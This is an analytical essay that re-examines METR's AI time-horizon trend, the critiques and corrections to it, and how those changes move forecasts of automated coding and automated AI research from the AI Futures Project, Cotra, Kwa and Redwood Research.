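For GPT-5, a = 4.1 and b = −0.58, while for the human baseliners a′ = 2.55 and b′ = −0.39. The unrounded values give a crossing point of 269 minutes. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

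For the models in the post, 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months, while these human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months. The difference comes from how the human-relative horizon is defined, since it becomes infinite as the slopes b and b′ become equal. The post argues that this measure should therefore grow faster than exponentially, and a statistical comparison strongly favoured such a curve. The same test slightly favoured an exponential for ordinary 50% horizons. The author warns that these results depend heavily on which models are included.

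The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is. The model's slope was −0.40, almost the same as the human slope, so its estimated horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The author doesn't take this number literally. METR considers its human success rates weak evidence because the baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's fit implies, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes, which is less than the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same assumption.

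Barry's results also suggest that failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's human-relative horizon, because they flatten the model's curve and bring its slope closer to the human one. One reader suspected this had happened with Opus 4.5. The post also appeared before METR removed the extra term that made every model's curve too flat. The 1.9-month figure is therefore not a correction to METR's doubling time. A human comparison could still be useful, but it would need results from people with good reasons to finish the long tasks.

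### Whether the method builds in the trend

*How to game the METR plot*, by shash42, argues that METR's method turns almost any progress into exponential growth, in which case agreement between the reanalyses would mean little. shash42 calculated horizons from each model's overall score and the lengths of the tasks, with β fixed at 0.7, and found the same exponential trend even though the calculation ignored which tasks each model had solved. shash42 also pointed out that METR mainly adds models that it expects to be among the best.

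A METR researcher replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. As a quick test, the researcher replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log human time. Some of the fits were very poor and the error bars were huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The researcher attributed this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly in log length and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate.

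We can write this explanation as a formula. If there are k tasks per doubling of human time and the shortest takes t₀, a model with horizon h completes about

N = k log₂(h/t₀)

tasks. If N rises by n a year, the horizon doubles every k/n years. With 7 tasks per doubling, 20 new successes a year give a doubling time of 128 days, and 10 a year give 256 days.

Raw scores and log horizons rise together because the tasks are evenly spaced, but the spacing doesn't create the growth in horizons. If METR doubled the number of one-hour tasks, models that could do them would complete more tasks, but the task length at which a model succeeds half the time would stay about the same.

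shash42 objected that a straight line isn't very different from a logistic curve. Another reader had already tried a method that assumes much less. For each task length, it estimated the success rate from nearby tasks only and checked whether 50% was a plausible value. The horizon was the median of the lengths that passed. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, but the overall trend was similar. shash42 then wrote of moving towards the view that the logistic fit doesn't matter.

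The post also questioned whether longer tasks are harder for models when the SWAA tasks are excluded. When a reader repeated METR's analysis without them, average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 points with SWAA included. But human time explained less of the variation, with R² falling from 0.83 to 0.51. A METR author noted that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² even if the underlying relationship is the same.

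Another reader accepted the calculation but questioned what a doubling means. Opus 4.5 completed about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. That progress would look modest on a chart of raw scores, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The METR author replied that a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. Its user has to step in half as often, but each time has more code to understand and more complicated failures to fix. On tasks much longer than the model's horizon, the author would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made the work only about 1.2 times as fast.

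## What the corrections do to forecast dates

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon, counts the doublings left and multiplies. If the best horizon today is h, the target is T and the doubling time is D, then

time left = D × log₂(T/h)

The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 was 27 hours. A common target is one month of full-time work, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. They chose it partly because new employees often become useful after about a month, and a model with that horizon might likewise learn the background of a project. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 hours to five work-years (about 10,000 hours) takes 8.5.

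| Doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to five work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months (September 2027) | 31 months (June 2029) |
| 4.3 months | 11 months (October 2027) | 37 months (December 2029) |
| 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 60 months (November 2031) |

If the true doubling time is 7 months instead of 3.6, the first target arrives 9 months later and the second almost two and a half years later. A slope error shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away.

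A level error shifts the forecast date by the same amount for every target. If the true horizon is half the measured one, models need one extra doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the fast rate and 7 months at the slow one. A tenfold overstatement adds 3.3 doublings, or about one year at the fast rate and two at the slow one.

### Applying the corrections

An error that has grown with release date makes the measured horizon of today's models too long, so more doublings remain than the forecast assumes, and also makes the measured doubling time too short. The next table applies errors of the sizes found so far to the 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time. Most of those sizes come from TH1.1, so they are only illustrative for TH2.

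| Assumed error | Corrected horizon | Corrected doubling time | Time to a work-month | Time to five work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 9 months | 31 months |
| Broken long tasks hide 0.74 doublings | 45 hours | 3.3 months | 6 months | 26 months |
| Noise in human times, level only (36% cut) | 17 hours | 3.6 months | 12 months | 33 months |
| Leaks as large as Opus 4.6's fall on private tasks | 16 hours | 3.9 months | 13 months | 36 months |
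| Recorded times of the longest tasks twice the true ones | 13.5 hours | 4.6 months | 17 months | 43 months |
| Recorded times of the longest tasks five times the true ones | 5.4 hours | 7.0 months | 35 months | 76 months |

Correcting for leaked solutions would delay the forecast date for month-long tasks by about 4 months, even if leaks explain the whole fall in Opus 4.6's horizon. Poor estimates of human time could cause longer delays. A twofold error in the estimates for the longest tasks would delay the near target by 7 months and the far one by about a year, while a fivefold error would delay them by two years and almost four years. The corrections overlap, so we can't simply add up the delays.

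### The sensitivity analysis of 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested how much their forecast date for month-long tasks depended on the data and the method. For each source of error, they changed the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded when it reached 167 hours. They varied which tasks, runs and models entered the fit, multiplied the human completion times by random factors, and tried ten combinations of settings for task weighting and for a term that favours flatter success curves.

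The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval was narrow because the analysis gave little probability to doubling times much longer than 8 months. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought the date forward much further, with half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, but that trend was based on seven models.

None of the random changes covered a future change in the trend, or the possibility that the trend doesn't hold for real work. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to these two possibilities. They thought that training models to act as agents, and later automating AI research, would probably speed up growth, while limits on computing power could slow it down.

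The trend has changed. A horizon that doubles every 207 days and reaches month-long tasks (167 hours) in mid-2029 would pass 27 hours around the start of 2028. METR measured a 27-hour horizon more than a year before that, although on a different task suite. Extrapolating from that measurement puts month-long tasks between September 2027 and June 2028, depending on the doubling time. The central date has therefore moved one to two years earlier, which is more than leaks or random noise in human task times would move it.

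### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Forecasters can also fix a date and predict the horizon, as Cotra did in January 2026 when she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and predicted a longer horizon than the long-run trend implied because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

After METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours for tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

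The table shows the horizon at the end of 2026 for three starting points and three doubling times. The last row uses Opus 4.6's horizon after METR's correction for noise in the human times.

| Starting point | 196-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 110 hours |
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 38 hours | 68 hours | 156 hours |
| Opus 4.6, corrected to 7.6 hours | 24 hours | 43 hours | 99 hours |

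Cotra's original 80th percentile is about what the 131-day doubling time gives. To get from 12 hours in February to 100 hours in December, horizons must double every 108 days, so the revision assumed both the new starting point and growth close to the fastest measured. Cotra did not correct for contamination.

METR measured 27 hours in November, which is closest to the slow end of the table, but the comparison is unreliable because the task suite changed.

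Cotra also doubts whether very long targets mean much. A team can usefully split up a month-long project, but not a one-hour debugging task. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle them with good record-keeping. The remaining doublings up to five work-years would then matter much less, and so would an error in how long each one takes. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work fully, because planning how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months.

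### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the scenario *AI 2027* and has built a more detailed model of when AI will automate its own development. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version used METR's time horizons to set how capable such a system must be.

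That version lets time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The reason for expecting this is that an AI able to do everything people can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues also note. Steady doubling never reaches infinity. If each doubling instead takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

where D is the length of the first doubling. Suppose q = 0.9, so that each doubling takes 10% less time. Starting from D = 3.6 months, models reach five work-years after 21 months instead of 31, and an infinite horizon after 36. Starting from D = 7 months, they take 42 months instead of 60, and 70 months to infinity.

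The value of q is mostly guesswork. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this assumption alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range is far larger than any delay in the table of corrections.

Growth could also slow down. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses the January 2026 update, expects a return to 7-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning. By the post's calculation, horizons would reach about six months of work in early 2028 if they instead kept doubling every 3.5 months through 2027. Even if growth later returned to the slower rate, two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of 7-month doublings,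 keeping models two years ahead of the slower trend.

The model's inputs have changed several times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the model's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Daniel Kokotajlo's version and 4.5 in Eli Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

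Extrapolating with a constant doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much the shorter doubling time contributed to the change in the forecast. A horizon of three work-years is 12.3 doublings above Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the forecast date 18 months earlier, and lowering the target to one work-year then moves it another 6 months earlier. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three quarters of the change in this simple version, though the full model also includes faster-than-exponential growth.

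The update describes METR's trend as flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. None of the changes it lists corrects for leaked solutions or faulty scoring. If leaks had added 0.25 doublings a year to the growth rate, correcting for them would lengthen Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.4, and the steady extrapolation would reach one work-year about 4 months later.

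### Replacing the time horizon with uplift

By August the project preferred another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give two serious weaknesses of time horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and researchers disagree strongly about how much growth will speed up.

Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

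5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring this forward to November 2027, and one of 7 months would delay it to early 2029. The current uplift matters as well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thinks gave too low a figure. Starting there would add almost two years.

Benchmark leaks can't distort uplift, but the 5-month doubling time draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and they may have exaggerated it. Lifland and his co-authors argue that exaggeration would make the uplift estimates too high but have little effect on the doubling time, unless the exaggeration had grown a lot over time.

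Their final forecasts combine uplift, company revenue and time horizons, with the most weight on uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is limited evidence because he guessed the parameters for all three and, according to the update, existing views may have influenced the choices.

The three authors' median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Halstead's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2050 and Lifland's from 2027 to 2070. Correcting the doubling time for contamination would hardly change intervals that wide.

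### The November 2026 revision

The project's latest revision depends even less on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

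The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's model implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

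| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

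None of the simple methods uses METR's doubling time, so their dates would stay the same if it were 7 months instead of 3.6. Only the full model's dates might change, through parameters set earlier. The estimate of the speed-up is a larger source of error. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its dates became later, because fewer of the remaining runs showed very fast growth.

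This evidence avoids benchmark artifacts, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Cotra (2026) starts from the same assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and argues that a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration is self-reinforcing. That argument also doesn't rely directly on time horizons.

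### A forecast without time horizons

Kwa had already left time horizons out of his February 2026 model because he considered them too poorly defined to show whether growth is speeding up. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It predicts that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Two equations describe how this happens:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

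f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − f, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how much harder improvements become. The second equation gives f as a function of effective compute, which is C times S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

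In a simplified calculation, the doubling time is replaced by v, the rise in the log-odds of automation for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of effective compute. METR assumes that in early 2026 computing power grew 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grew 13-fold and its logarithm rose by 2.6 a year. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% raises the log-odds by 5.1, which takes 5.1/(2.6v) years at constant growth. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, which puts 99% automation between early 2029 and mid-2034.

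In the full model, too, slower automation (a higher 1/v) and a higher β delay the date most, while the other parameters have modest effects. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is still 2034. Kwa made the model deliberately conservative by ruling out both full automation and faster-than-exponential growth in capability.

The model doesn't use a time-horizon doubling time, so changing that figure from 3.6 to 7 months doesn't change the forecast date, and the model needs no correction for leaked tasks. Benchmark artifacts could still affect the forecast through v, because one way Kwa suggests to estimate v is to combine time horizons with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work.

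### Reliability and real work

Going by the 2025 data, a forecaster who wants a model to succeed 80% of the time has to start from a horizon 4 to 6 times shorter. Reaching a target then takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings, which delays it by 7 to 9 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by 14 to 18 months if it is 7 months.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that, with a doubling time of 170 days, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, which would take about three years with a doubling time of 131 days and almost five with 207 days. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had little confidence in the extrapolation because computing power might grow more slowly by then, while horizons might grow faster than exponentially.

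The difference between benchmarks and real work can matter even more. Ramez Naam estimates that 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are 33 to 41 times below METR's extrapolated trend. A constant gap of that size is a level error of 5.0 to 5.4 doublings, which would delay any target by about a year and a half if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about three years if they double every 7 months.

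If the gap is growing, the delay has no fixed limit. Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which is 1.6 doublings in about five months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizons grow by only 1.4 doublings in that time, so horizons on real work would not have grown at all. That seems unlikely, which suggests that the estimates are too rough to establish a trend. But even a much slower widening would matter more than the corrections for leaks.

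On other tasks, models may be far ahead of METR's trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. One work-year is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours, which would take almost two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Models could therefore reach work-year horizons on these tasks about two years before METR's trend does. Yet the same post put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.
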